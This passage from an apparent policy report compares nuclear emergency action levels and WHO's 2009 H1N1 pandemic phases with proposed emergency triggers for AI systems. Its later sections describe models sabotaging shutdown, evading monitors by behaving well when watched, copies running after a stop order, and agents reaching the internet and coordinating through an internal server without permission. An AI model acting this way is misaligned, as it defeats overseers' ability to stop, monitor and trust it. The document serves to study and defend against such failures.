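The nuclear table depends on a great deal of prior knowledge, which anyone writing an equivalent for AI would need to consider. Engineers know at what temperatures cladding starts to fail, roughly how much of it must fail before a major release is possible, and the order in which many accidents unfold. Where the physics is less certain, as with how the containment behaves after core damage, they can choose a cautious threshold because they know what they are uncertain about.

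The scheme also needs sensors that measure the right things and keep working in an accident. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered US plants to install reliable water-level instruments in their spent-fuel pools, and NEI then wrote three EALs that use them. Lochbaum reports that earthquake monitors at River Bend in Louisiana were out of service at times in 2004 and 2005. Some of the plant's EALs depended on those monitors, and workers had provided no adequate substitute.

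Reactors come in few designs, which change slowly, but even within the nuclear industry a new technology can require a new scheme. Revision 6 has separate barrier tables for pressurised and boiling water reactors, with values that each plant fills in. Large reactors with passive safety systems, which depend on forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps, have their own guidance. A draft of Revision 7 of NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* excludes small modular reactors and newer types such as those cooled by molten salt, because their accidents develop more slowly and release less radioactive material.

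Finally, someone on every shift must have the training and authority to declare an emergency. The first people to use the list are control room operators, who may have little help and be trying to save the reactor at the same time. NEI therefore recommends aids such as a wallboard of the conditions and reminders in other procedures to check them. US planning criteria let the person in charge begin emergency measures immediately, without a superior's permission.

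## Should spread raise the tier when harm is mild? The 2009 H1N1 pandemic

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO), like the nuclear industry, had written its triggers in advance. A nuclear plant's triggers mostly depend on how close the plant is to hurting people, but WHO's six phases for pandemic influenza depended on how far a new virus had spread. That June, WHO moved to the top phase for a virus that gave most patients a week of ordinary flu, and critics accused it of declaring a false pandemic.

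Much of what is known about WHO's decisions comes from *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a report by a committee of outside experts that WHO appointed and Harvey Fineberg chaired.

### The six phases

WHO revised its phases in guidance published in April 2009. The table gives the criterion for each phase and the main action for countries the virus had already reached. A "new virus" here means an animal flu virus or one that mixes animal and human flu genes.

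| Phase | Criterion | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flu virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people | Prepare and rehearse plans |
| 2 | An animal flu virus has infected people | Same as phase 1 |
| 3 | A new virus has caused scattered cases or small clusters, but does not pass between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Same as phase 1 |
| 4 | A new virus is passing between people and can sustain community-level outbreaks | Rapid containment |
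| 5 | Two or more countries in the same WHO region have sustained community-level outbreaks of the virus | Carry out the national pandemic plan |
| 6 | As phase 5, plus outbreaks of the same kind in at least one country in a different WHO region | Same as phase 5 |

Three countries are enough for phase 6 if two are in one of WHO's six regions and the third is in another. Infected travellers do not count unless they start outbreaks that continue in the community. None of the criteria depends on how ill the virus makes people. WHO planned to rate severity separately as mild, intermediate or severe. It advised caution about tying national measures directly to that global rating, because countries would differ.

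Phases 5 and 6 called for the same actions, so moving from one to the other was not supposed to change what any country did. That step later caused most of the controversy. WHO's review called the structure needlessly complex because it had more stages than distinct responses. *Pandemic H1N1 2010* (Neira, 2010), a set of slides from WHO's influenza programme, says WHO had kept six phases to avoid disrupting national plans that already used them.

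### From phase 3 to phase 6 in under seven weeks

| Date | WHO's decision | What was known |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | Declares an international public health emergency but stays at phase 3 | Nearly 1,000 mostly unconfirmed cases in Mexico, including 59 deaths, and a handful of confirmed cases in the United States |
| 27 April | Phase 4 | Confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom as well |
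| 29 April | Phase 5 | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries |
| 11 June | Phase 6 | More than 26,000 confirmed cases in over 70 countries |
| 10 August 2010 | End of the pandemic and the emergency | Confirmed cases in more than 200 countries and territories |

When WHO declared phase 4, it was already too late for rapid containment, the main response planned for that phase. Rapid containment means surrounding the first outbreak with quarantine and antiviral drugs, and planners thought they would have three weeks at most to do it. On 27 April the Emergency Committee, a group of experts who advise WHO's Director-General, recommended phase 4 but also advised that the virus had spread too far to contain. The guidance had warned that a virus with mild symptoms might spread widely before anyone noticed it.

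Phase 5 was more useful. WHO had stockpiled an antiviral drug, oseltamivir, for a containment operation, and it now sent three million courses to Mexico and 71 poorer countries. The shipments arrived between 7 and 25 May. Waiting for proof that the virus was deadly would have delayed them with little benefit, since the drugs were already packed.

WHO took another six weeks to move to phase 6. By 18 May, Japan, which is in a different WHO region from Mexico and the United States, had 129 confirmed cases. A case count alone does not prove sustained community spread, but some epidemiologists later argued that WHO had waited several weeks after the virus qualified as a pandemic. According to WHO's review, it did hold back until the evidence was undeniable. Unlike the director of a US nuclear plant, WHO had no deadline, so it could delay a declaration that many governments did not want.

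WHO then stayed at its highest level for 14 months. In June 2010 the Emergency Committee thought that the worst had probably passed in many parts of the world but that it was too early to relax. WHO's scale had a "post-peak" period for this situation, but WHO did not use it.

### What phase 6 set off

When Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, announced phase 6, she called the pandemic moderate and said most patients recovered without treatment. "Moderate" was not one of the three ratings in the guidance WHO had published seven weeks earlier, and WHO had not defined the term. The next day a statement from its Western Pacific office, WHO (2009), said the phase showed how far the virus had spread and was "not a sign the disease has grown more dangerous". It advised governments to match their responses to local circumstances.

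Some governments had already given up part of that freedom by signing advance-purchase agreements with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. WHO's own guidance, however, said that the process of deciding whether to switch factories to pandemic vaccine could begin independently of any phase change, because production takes so long.

Many national plans also assumed a much deadlier disease. Planners had spent a decade preparing mainly for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. A government whose plan prescribed fixed measures at phase 6 would have to take them against H1N1 or explain why it was not following the plan. At the World Health Assembly on 18 May, Britain, Japan and other countries therefore asked WHO to consider severity before going to phase 6. They worried that the declaration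 would cause panic and set off expensive measures against a mostly mild illness. Doshi reports in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* that WHO briefly considered adding a severity index to the phases, then decided that developing one was too complex.

France's early commitment to buy vaccine proved costly. It ordered 94 million doses, enough for 47 million people at the two doses each that experts expected them to need. Trials then showed that one dose was usually enough, so half the order would have covered the same number of people. By the time supplies were plentiful, public interest had faded. France cancelled 50 million doses in January 2010 and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. Much of the surplus came from uncertainty about the dose, so it would have existed even if the virus had been more dangerous.

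WHO's pandemic phases did not cause every excessive response. Mexico started closing schools around its capital before WHO had raised the phase. Several countries banned pork from North America and one ordered the slaughter of all its pigs, although there was no evidence that people caught the virus from pork. A severity criterion for phase 6 would not have prevented these measures.

### Why nobody could measure severity in time

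The figures that countries had reported to WHO by 18 May show the difficulty:

| Country | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Deaths per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 3,103 | 68 | 2.2% |
| United States | 5,123 | 5 | 0.1% |

The 1918 pandemic killed an estimated 2–3% of the people who caught it, and those of 1957 and 1968 killed less than 0.2%. The new virus looked about as deadly as the 1918 virus on the Mexican figures, but more like those of 1957 and 1968 on the American figures. At the time, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a Pandemic Severity Index, which sorted pandemics into five categories by the percentage of infected people who died. The Mexican figure falls in the highest category and the American one, just under 0.1%, in the lowest. WHO had considered a similar index in 2008 and rejected it because conditions varied too much between countries.

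Most of the discrepancy probably came from undercounting cases. People with a mild fever rarely get a laboratory test, so a country that tests mainly its sickest patients will overestimate the death rate. If Mexico had confirmed only one infection in a hundred, its 68 deaths would imply a rate of about 0.02%, which is in the range that later studies found. But deaths also lag behind cases while an outbreak is growing, which makes the disease look milder than it is.

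Hospital records were also hard to interpret. Among 899 patients admitted in Mexico by 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. But Mexico and some other countries at first admitted every known case to slow the spread, while countries with few beds admitted only some cases. Many countries also had no record of how a normal flu season affected their hospitals.

The uncertainty lasted for months. In August 2009 a council of scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The CDC later estimated that between 8,870 and 18,300 had died, compared with about 36,000 in an average flu season at the time.

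Laboratories worldwide had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010. Many people had died without being tested, and in 2012 researchers led by the CDC used a model to estimate about 284,000 deaths in the virus's first year (range 151,700 to 575,400), about 15 times the confirmed count. Better data therefore showed that an infection was much less likely to be fatal than the first Mexican figures suggested, even though the pandemic had killed far more people than the official count.

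Even with good data, "mild" depends on what is measured. WHO estimated that ordinary seasonal flu killed 250,000 to 500,000 people a year, so 2009 was unremarkable by total deaths. But seasonal flu mostly kills old people, and 87% of the Americans who died in the pandemic were under 65. The risk of death was seven times that of a typical season for American children and 12 times for working-age adults. The pandemic therefore ranks well above an ordinary flu season if officials count years of life lost instead of deaths.

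### The dispute over the definition

From at least February 2003, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness opened by describing an influenza pandemic as causing epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, five days after declaring phase 5, WHO removed those words in response to a CNN reporter's question, without noting the change. The next day it added that pandemics could be mild or severe.

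In June 2010 the Council of Europe, a 47-country body separate from the European Union, cited the edit as evidence that WHO had changed its definition, allegedly so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the virus caused severe disease. The Council also objected that WHO had kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret, which made it hard for outsiders to rule out ties to vaccine manufacturers.

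WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of its formal definition, had never gone to member states, and had been on its website only "for some months". Doshi found that it had been there for more than six years and agreed with other WHO documents, including one from 2005 that predicted large numbers of deaths. But he also found that the phrase played no part in the June decision, which WHO based on the geographic criteria for phase 6. He concluded that WHO had not changed its formal definition of pandemic influenza because it had never had one and had defined only the phases.

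A change in the phases themselves may matter more than the web page. Doshi cites an argument that H1N1 would not have qualified under the 2005 guidance, which required a new subtype of the virus, because other H1N1 viruses were already circulating in people. The 2009 guidance required only a new mixture of genes.

WHO's review compared the 1999, 2005 and 2009 versions of the guidance. Under the 1999 version, WHO would declare a pandemic once a new subtype had spread from one country to others and the pattern of disease showed that "serious morbidity and mortality is likely" in some part of the population. The 2005 version listed severity among the factors that might distinguish phases 3, 4 and 5. Only the 2009 version clearly separated severity from spread. The review concluded that severity had never been a required part of the definition, but the 1999 wording reads as though it was.

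But the timing counts strongly against a plot. WHO began the revision in November 2007 and published a draft for comment in October 2008, months before anyone detected the virus. Unluckily, it posted the final version on 25 April 2009, the day it declared the international emergency.

Some of the replies published alongside Doshi's article rejected the idea that the term was hard to define. *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, a commentary from ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, makes the same point by citing a standard dictionary of epidemiology. It defines a pandemic as an epidemic over a very wide area that crosses borders and usually affects many people, with no mention of severity. Another reply pointed out that the 2009 guidance described phases 5 and 6 together as the pandemic period. On that reading, WHO had declared a pandemic on 29 April, before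 it edited the page. Others wanted planners to worry less about definitions and respond to the harm they observed.

WHO used the word "pandemic" correctly by the dictionary definition, but that doesn't make it a good trigger for emergency plans. Doshi's best argument is that governments wrote special plans for pandemics because they expected pandemics to be worse than seasonal flu. If a pandemic can be as mild as an ordinary season, the declaration alone is a poor reason to activate those plans.

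The review found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, and noted that WHO had delayed phase 6 rather than rushing it. It also said that critics must judge the decisions by what people knew at the time. But it criticized WHO for feeding the suspicion. WHO had been slow to admit that its descriptions of a pandemic were inconsistent. It did not publish the names of the Emergency Committee's members until August 2010, when it also disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. At the move to phase 5, Chan had consulted only the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur.

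WHO had appointed the reviewers, so its critics had some reason to doubt their independence, but the reviewers had full access to internal documents and did criticize WHO. They recommended a simpler scale, perhaps with only a baseline, an alert and a pandemic phase. They saw no need to make severity part of the definition, but they wanted WHO to measure the severity of every flu epidemic so that officials would have practice and a basis for comparison when the next pandemic began.

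### What changed afterwards

According to PAHO's *Facts About the Definition of the Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009*, a statement from WHO's regional office for the Americas, WHO was working to include clinical severity in the general definition of a pandemic. But the guidance WHO issued in June 2013 left severity out of the definition. It has four phases (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) and defines the pandemic phase as a period of global spread of a new subtype, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO simplifies pandemic alert system after criticism* (2013).

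The bigger change was that the global phases no longer determined what each country should do. In a set of answers about the new guidance, WHO (2013) calls the phases an "average" of the situation in all countries and tells governments to base their decisions on their own circumstances. During the alert phase, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another is still preparing. A later edition of the guidance, WHO (2017), calls this "uncoupling global phases from national actions". A phase that describes the state of the world but triggers no measures is no longer an emergency tier, so each government needs tiers of its own.

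New methods for rating severity fill part of the gap. The CDC replaced its index with a framework that scores transmissibility and clinical severity separately. Early in a pandemic, analysts only judge whether each is on the low or high side. Once they have better data, they rate transmissibility from 1 to 5 and clinical severity from 1 to 7. WHO's Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment, introduced in 2017, grades transmissibility, seriousness of disease and impact against each country's past flu seasons. Countries can use it every winter, as the review had recommended. With separate scores, a virus like H1N1 can rate high for spread and low for seriousness, but someone still has to decide what response that combination warrants.

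Amendments to the International Health Regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, added a "pandemic emergency" above the existing international emergency. The United States rejected them. The new level applies to a communicable disease that already counts as an international emergency and meets all four of these conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
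- it is exceeding those countries' capacity to treat patients, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, fair and better-coordinated international action involving all of government and society

Under these rules, spread alone would not have justified declaring a pandemic emergency in 2009. When WHO declared phase 6, hospitals in most countries were coping, though some areas were under strain. But because a high risk is sufficient, WHO might have declared a pandemic emergency in late April based on the Mexican data. It would then have had to decide when the risk was no longer high. The new level takes harm into account, but it is open to the same disputes about probability as any ranking by expected harm.

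### Wrong criterion or wrong responses?

The case against using spread as the criterion is that WHO used its highest alert for a pandemic that caused about as many deaths as seasonal flu, governments bought vaccine they did not use, and the next warning became harder to believe. If phase 6 had also required severe disease, WHO would probably never have declared it.

That would have been the right outcome for H1N1, but the same rule could fail badly with a dangerous virus. The first vaccines were ready in late September 2009, about 20 weeks after laboratories isolated the virus. If work on them had started only on 1 September, when severity was clearer, the first doses would have arrived in mid-January, after the autumn wave had peaked in North America. According to the review, governments also had to order vaccines while severity was still very uncertain.

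On the other reading, the mistake was tying fixed responses to the phase. Suppose a country can order vaccine for $500 million or close its schools for $10 billion, and that either measure would have a net benefit of $20 billion in a severe pandemic and no benefit in a mild one. By the earlier rule for false alarms, the vaccine is worth ordering if the chance of a severe pandemic is above about 2.4%, and the schools are worth closing if it is above 33%. An official who thought the chance was 10% in May 2009 should have ordered the vaccine and left the schools open. Officials following a plan that tied both measures to phase 6 would have either closed the schools unnecessarily or failed to order the vaccine, whichever criterion WHO used for the phase.

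This reading fits the evidence better. Acting on spread worked well for measures that were cheap or slow to prepare, such as sending out antiviral drugs and developing a vaccine. It worked badly where a statement about geographic spread triggered a large commitment under a contract or plan. Governments could have reduced the waste by ordering vaccine in stages, with a right to cancel later batches once they knew more about the virus and the required dose.

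WHO is partly to blame for that link. It told countries, in a table, to carry out their national plans at phases 5 and 6, and it had no usable severity rating that governments could have written into their contracts instead.

Uncoupling the phases from all national action also has a drawback, because governments can easily ignore an alarm that commits them to nothing. WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March, when WHO began calling it a pandemic, a word that by then had no legal force. A safer arrangement would let spread alone automatically trigger preparation and other cheap measures, and require some evidence of severity for expensive ones.

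### Where the comparison with AI holds

Early reports of an AI fault are likely to be as unrepresentative as the first Mexican cases. In the invoice case, forty firms noticed losses totalling $60,000, an average of $1,500 each. If another 400 firms had each lost $100 without noticing, counting them would raise the total to $100,000 but lower the average to about $227, so an official who looked only at the average would think the problem was getting smaller.

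Other organizations could also write an AI emergency tier into their contracts. An insurer might stop covering an AI product at level three, or a bank might have to disconnect it. The body declaring the tier would then face the same pressure as WHO did in May 2009, from governments and companies that accepted its facts but feared the consequences of the label. The body would need to know what others had tied to each level before declaring it.

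WHO's geographic criteria would work poorly for AI. A virus needs weeks to establish itself in three countries, so reaching a second region is evidence of how well it spreads. A faulty update to a popular AI product can reach twenty countries within an hour and would go straight to the top phase, although its reach shows only that the product has customers there. The criteria suit AI faults that spread from system to system better than faults that reach many places only because the product is widely used.

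Flu experts also had far more evidence. They had data from three earlier pandemics and from a surveillance network that WHO had run since 1952, which covered about a hundred countries by 2009. Even so, for months they could not agree on how severe H1N1 was. Most AI faults have no such network and no normal season to compare with. Past behaviour is also a weaker guide for AI faults. Flu viruses can become more dangerous too, but nobody directs the change, whereas an attacker who finds a harmless fault in an AI agent can make it harmful overnight.

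The case for acting before severity is known depends partly on how long the response takes. Governments had to commit to a vaccine months before they needed it, whereas a company that hosts its own AI agent can pause it in minutes and restart it the same day. If the fault is spreading slowly and does little damage at first, the company can reasonably wait a few hours for better evidence, unless the agent's weights are already on the internet, where nobody can recall them.

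## Can emergency conditions for AI systems be written in advance?

Researchers have begun to propose conditions, such as the theft of a model's weights, that would trigger an AI emergency before harm occurs because there is no time to wait for proof. Their lists are short, and most of the conditions are harder to assess than a gauge reading in a nuclear control room.

### Three triggers that need no confirmed harm

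Gomez and colleagues ask three questions about every incident that passes their test for AI involvement:

- Has a model given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon?
- Has someone taken the weights of a model that would make serious misuse much easier without its safeguards, and has nobody confirmed that the copy is contained?
- Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents?

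A yes to any one question escalates the incident, regardless of the damage so far. On the second and third questions, doubt counts as a yes. A developer that has not confirmed it can shut a system down must escalate as if it had tried and failed. This gives it a reason to find out quickly. The first question has no such default. Someone has to judge whether the help was "expert-level", and that may take a specialist several hours.

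The closest precedent is a list in the International Health Regulations. A country must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild poliovirus or a new subtype of influenza in people, however mild the outbreak. The comparison with AI is limited, because a laboratory can test for smallpox and doctors know what it does. Gomez and colleagues expect the AI list to need regular review as models change.

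They justify acting before harm when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger developing and the harm it causes. Theft of model weights meets all three. Helping someone build a weapon fits the last two better than the first, because building it may take months and the AI developer sees the conversation but not the laboratory.

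A combined view is needed beyond these triggers too. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Gomez and colleagues cite this as a failure of harm-based thresholds, but none of their triggers covers the case, and their framework excluded it in testing.

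Gomez and colleagues borrow their treatment of irreversible harm from environmental economics. In 1974 the economists Arrow and Fisher showed that when an action may do permanent damage and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the option to decide later has a value of its own. Gomez and colleagues define *D* as the share of the pre-incident state that nobody can restore, from 0 to 1. Responders start with the highest value of *D* that fits the first reports and revise it later. They estimate *D* separately for halting the harmful process, regaining control, restoring the technology and repairing the effects on society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for the last two as well.

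This estimate would flag too much if used alone. In the first hour there is little evidence to rule anything out, so the highest possible value will often be close to 1 even for a minor fault. The argument is strongest for responses that staff can undo, such as pausing an agent overnight.

### Grades of lost control and signs of its approach

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They sort events into three grades by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

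| Grade | Meaning | Concrete scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is fairly easy to contain | 0 | A coding agent deletes a company's database after an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain | 8 | An AI system escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to humanity as a whole | 4 | Human extinction |

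The boundary between the first two grades is about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least that much in losses. The playbook uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so in practice the two axes are a single measure. As a result, an agent that does little damage but resists every attempt to stop it doesn't clearly fit any grade.

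These grades depend on the outcome, so an official cannot use them to decide when to raise the alarm. Stix and colleagues recognise this difficulty, calling loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to tell when it began. They accept that some deviations may be early signs of something worse, but they also worry that officials without a clear definition will raise needless alarms over minor events.

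Somani and colleagues name deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs, but find no consensus on which signs are best. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tests for dangerous capabilities, continuous monitoring for suspicious user queries, and checks by computing providers for models copying themselves without permission. Test results mainly help determine a model's risk tier, while the monitoring and provider checks can reveal an emergency as it happens.

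Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, come closest to a written scale. They list seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of goals that only appeared correct in training
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

The levels run from 0, where there are no indications anywhere, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures do not work. At level 1, indications appear only in research. In initial trials by Palisade Research, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Level 3 can apply when two indicators occur in the same system, and level 4 when three do.

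Most of these conditions describe AI in general, much as WHO's phases described the whole world, but an engineer on duty needs to know the state of one system. Some are also too easy to meet. Level 3 covers repeated incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, and the evidence includes a study that found security vulnerabilities in about 12% of AI-generated code files. If insecure code counts, level 3 arguably applies already and will continue to apply. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

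*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues against relying on isolated warning signs. Existing studies do not establish which combination of behaviours would mean that a system is approaching loss of control, and which behaviours are only failures in a particular test. The framework divides three underlying factors into 13 observable aspects and assesses them together.

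### A barrier table for an AI system

Because researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, Stix and colleagues recommend controlling where people deploy a system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. These are easier for staff to observe than a model's goals, so they are a better basis for written triggers. The table below is this reference's own illustration, which applies the idea to the barriers used at nuclear plants. Its time limits are placeholders.

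| Barrier | Purpose | Potential loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Limits the networks, accounts and machines the system can use | An attempt to reach something outside the permitted list, even if a safeguard blocks it | Activity on a machine or account outside the list |
| Working monitoring | Lets staff see what the system is doing in time to intervene | No records for 15 minutes, or actions too fast for reviewers to keep up | Records that staff cannot reconstruct, or signs of tampering |
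| Ability to stop | Lets staff pause or shut down every copy | A failed shutdown drill, or an essential service that could not run without the system | A copy still running five minutes after a stop order |
| Custody of the weights | Keeps every copy of the model under the developer's control | Unexplained access to the stored weights | A copy outside the developer's control, or a suspected copy that the developer cannot rule out within 24 hours |

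Two of the conditions for potential loss come from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). If a system works faster than its overseers can detect and correct problems, the paper proposes slowing it down or holding back its outputs until they catch up. If other services depend so heavily on a system that nobody can safely shut it down, the system would have to stop safety-relevant work until it can be shut down safely.

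Loss of custody matters only for models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it can't happen to a model that has been openly released. The barriers combine into four levels, and the level to declare is the highest one that applies.

| Level | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One barrier potentially lost | Save the records, call in a second engineer and remove unnecessary permissions |
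| 2 | One barrier lost, or two potentially lost | Pause the system and notify the national authority |
| 3 | Two barriers lost, or three lost or potentially lost | Shut down every copy and warn organisations the system could have reached |
| 4 | Custody lost, or both confinement and the ability to stop lost | Ask cloud and network providers to cut the system off, and seek help from other governments |

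Losing custody leads straight to level 4 because the other barriers protect only the copies that the developer runs.

Suppose a company leaves a coding agent working overnight on its own servers:

| Time | What happens | Confinement | Monitoring | Ability to stop | Custody | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | The agent tries to reach an outside server and a firewall blocks it | Potentially lost | Intact | Intact | Intact | 1 |
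| 01:40 | No activity records have arrived for 15 minutes | Potentially lost | Potentially lost | Intact | Intact | 2 |
| 01:50 | Staff ordered a pause at 01:45, but one copy is still running | Potentially lost | Potentially lost | Lost | Intact | 3 |
| 02:30 | Another company finds that copy working on its servers | Lost | Potentially lost | Lost | Intact | 4 |

The developer reaches level 2 fifty minutes before anyone outside notices a problem. Even at 02:30, nobody has reported damage, only one other company is affected, and it is unclear whether the agent acted by itself or an intruder was directing it. A scale based on confirmed harm would still be at its lowest level.

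Until 02:30, however, a mistyped address, a full disk on the server that stores the records, and a job that was slow to close could also have explained the facts. Staff would have ordered the same shutdown if those had been the causes.

The table also leaves out some emergencies. All four barriers can hold while a model helps a user make a weapon, so the scheme would need Gomez and colleagues' first trigger as well.

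### Failures that nobody has listed

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that future systems may escape control in ways nobody has foreseen. This is less of a problem for a barrier table than for a list of dangerous behaviours, because the table depends on which protection has failed, not how it failed. For example, the table would still cover an agent that reached an outside server by an unknown method, because the agent would have left its confinement.

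Ortega defines an incident even more broadly, as any event that weakens a claim in the provider's safety argument. If a provider had claimed that its agent could not recognise when it was being tested, evidence to the contrary would count as an incident even if no barrier had failed. But the definition works only if the safety argument contains the claim that turns out to be false.

For emergencies that no written condition covers, the scheme needs a judgement clause like the one at nuclear plants. The person on duty could then declare an emergency level because, for example, the developer seemed about to lose control of the system. As at the plants, she could raise the level but not ignore a condition that the system had met.

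Slow changes are harder to catch. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which includes people becoming so dependent on AI that they lose the skills to manage without it. They could still shut the AI down, but not without serious harm. The table's condition about essential services covers this in principle, but there may be no particular day on which a hospital becomes unable to run without its AI. Switching the system off for one planned day each year would at least show whether the hospital can still run without it.

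### Barriers that fail together

Several safeguards give much more protection than one only if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with a set of independent safeguards that all fail together once in ten billion cases. By the same arithmetic, four independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in 100 million cases (0.01⁴).

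If there is also a 0.1% chance that a single event, such as the theft of an administrator's password, disables all four barriers at once, the chance of losing every barrier becomes 100,000 times higher, or about one in 1,000. Such an event would also take the system straight from normal to level 4, skipping the levels in between.

AI developers who use AI models to guard other AI models have a particular reason to expect both to fail in the same ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research that compared many pairs of models and found that their errors became more correlated as the models grew more capable. Models acting as judges also favoured models that resembled them. In another experiment, five coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the versions had substantial failures in common. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may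 therefore miss the mistakes the agent makes.

Developers can reduce the overlap by using a different model for monitoring, separate passwords for the stop system and a physical switch that no software can override. If two barriers still depend on the same server or account, the loss of one should count in the table as a potential loss of the other.

### Monitors that a capable model may evade

The table relies on staff noticing a lost barrier, but a capable model might behave well whenever it detected that someone was watching. Somani and colleagues note that models may act differently in tests than in real use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that tests before release will not be enough and that developers must keep monitoring systems afterwards.

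Emergency conditions can rely partly on measurements that the model does not produce. For example, a cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer is using, and a network operator can see where data is going. The conditions can also treat missing evidence as a warning, as the monitoring row does and as Gomez and colleagues do for the ability to shut a system down.

Neither measure helps if the monitor appears to be working but misses the bad behaviour it is meant to catch. Developers can check for this by planting harmless imitations of that behaviour and counting how many the monitor catches. Even good results leave some doubt, because a monitor that misses one event in 20 would still catch 60 out of 60 imitations about 5% of the time. The imitations may also be easier to spot than real bad behaviour by a more capable model. A clean reading from the monitor alone should therefore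 never cancel an alarm that another barrier has set off.

### Thresholds that developers set and read themselves

A developer that writes its own triggers can make them hard to meet, loosen them later or interpret ambiguous results in its own favour. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem in companies' risk tiers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk rises gradually without any step forcing a decision. An emergency scale would face the same pressure, since a level 3 declaration could take a product offline.

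Outside verification is the obvious remedy, but little of it exists. Somani and colleagues found that independent evaluators did little to validate developers' detection methods, and Gomez and colleagues found no system that independently verified the AI incident reports it collected. Ortega proposes giving a government agency the power to investigate incidents by testing the model extensively, with some access to its internal workings. The agency could then require improvements from every relevant provider, including those that had not yet had the same incident.

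An inspector cannot approve a declaration at 01:50, so most verification has to happen before or after the emergency. A regulator could approve the thresholds in advance and require a public explanation for any change. It could also run unannounced shutdown drills and, after an incident, compare the company's records with its declarations. Outsiders could supply some readings during the event. In the overnight case, the other company knew before the developer did that the agent had left its confinement.

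### Frequent false alarms

Blocked connections and missing records are ordinary events in a large computer system. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per day of making a blocked connection and the same chance of a gap in its records. That would produce about 20 level 1 conditions a day, nearly all of them harmless. If the two faults are independent, an agent somewhere in the company would have both on the same day only about four times a year, so requiring two potential losses for level 2 removes most of the false alarms. The requirement is less effective when the faults share a cause, because one network failure could produce both in thousands of agents at once.

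If level 1 conditions are triggered 20 times a day, they need an automatic response that causes almost no disruption, such as saving the records and removing permissions the system doesn't need. Gruetzemacher recommends "circuit-breakers" for accidental loss of control, which are automatic measures designed for a quick reset, like the halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast. A ten-minute pause does little harm if the alarm is false. If staff also record the cause of each false alarm, they can adjust the conditions that produce most of them, though a regulator should check that they are not just switching off inconvenient conditions.

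At the top of the scale, false alarms could be disastrous. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures include shutting down electricity and industrial production, and he warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. For an adversarial AI, he wants people to deliberately authorise each escalation. A written condition could reasonably trigger a pause of a company's agent without human approval, but when the next step is to switch off a country's power, it should trigger only a meeting of decision-makers.

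## Must an AI cause be established first? The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face could tell that an AI was acting, but not which model it was or whether a person had sent it. The agents were OpenAI's, and staff there had seen warning signs since May, but OpenAI did not discover that its own models were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. Both companies have published dated accounts, so each kind of trigger can be tested against the evidence available on a given day.

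### What each company knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of the early dates. In May the company was training research models whose agents were supposed to work separately and, for many tasks, without internet access. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task asked other agents to upload the file, leaving a note on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time.

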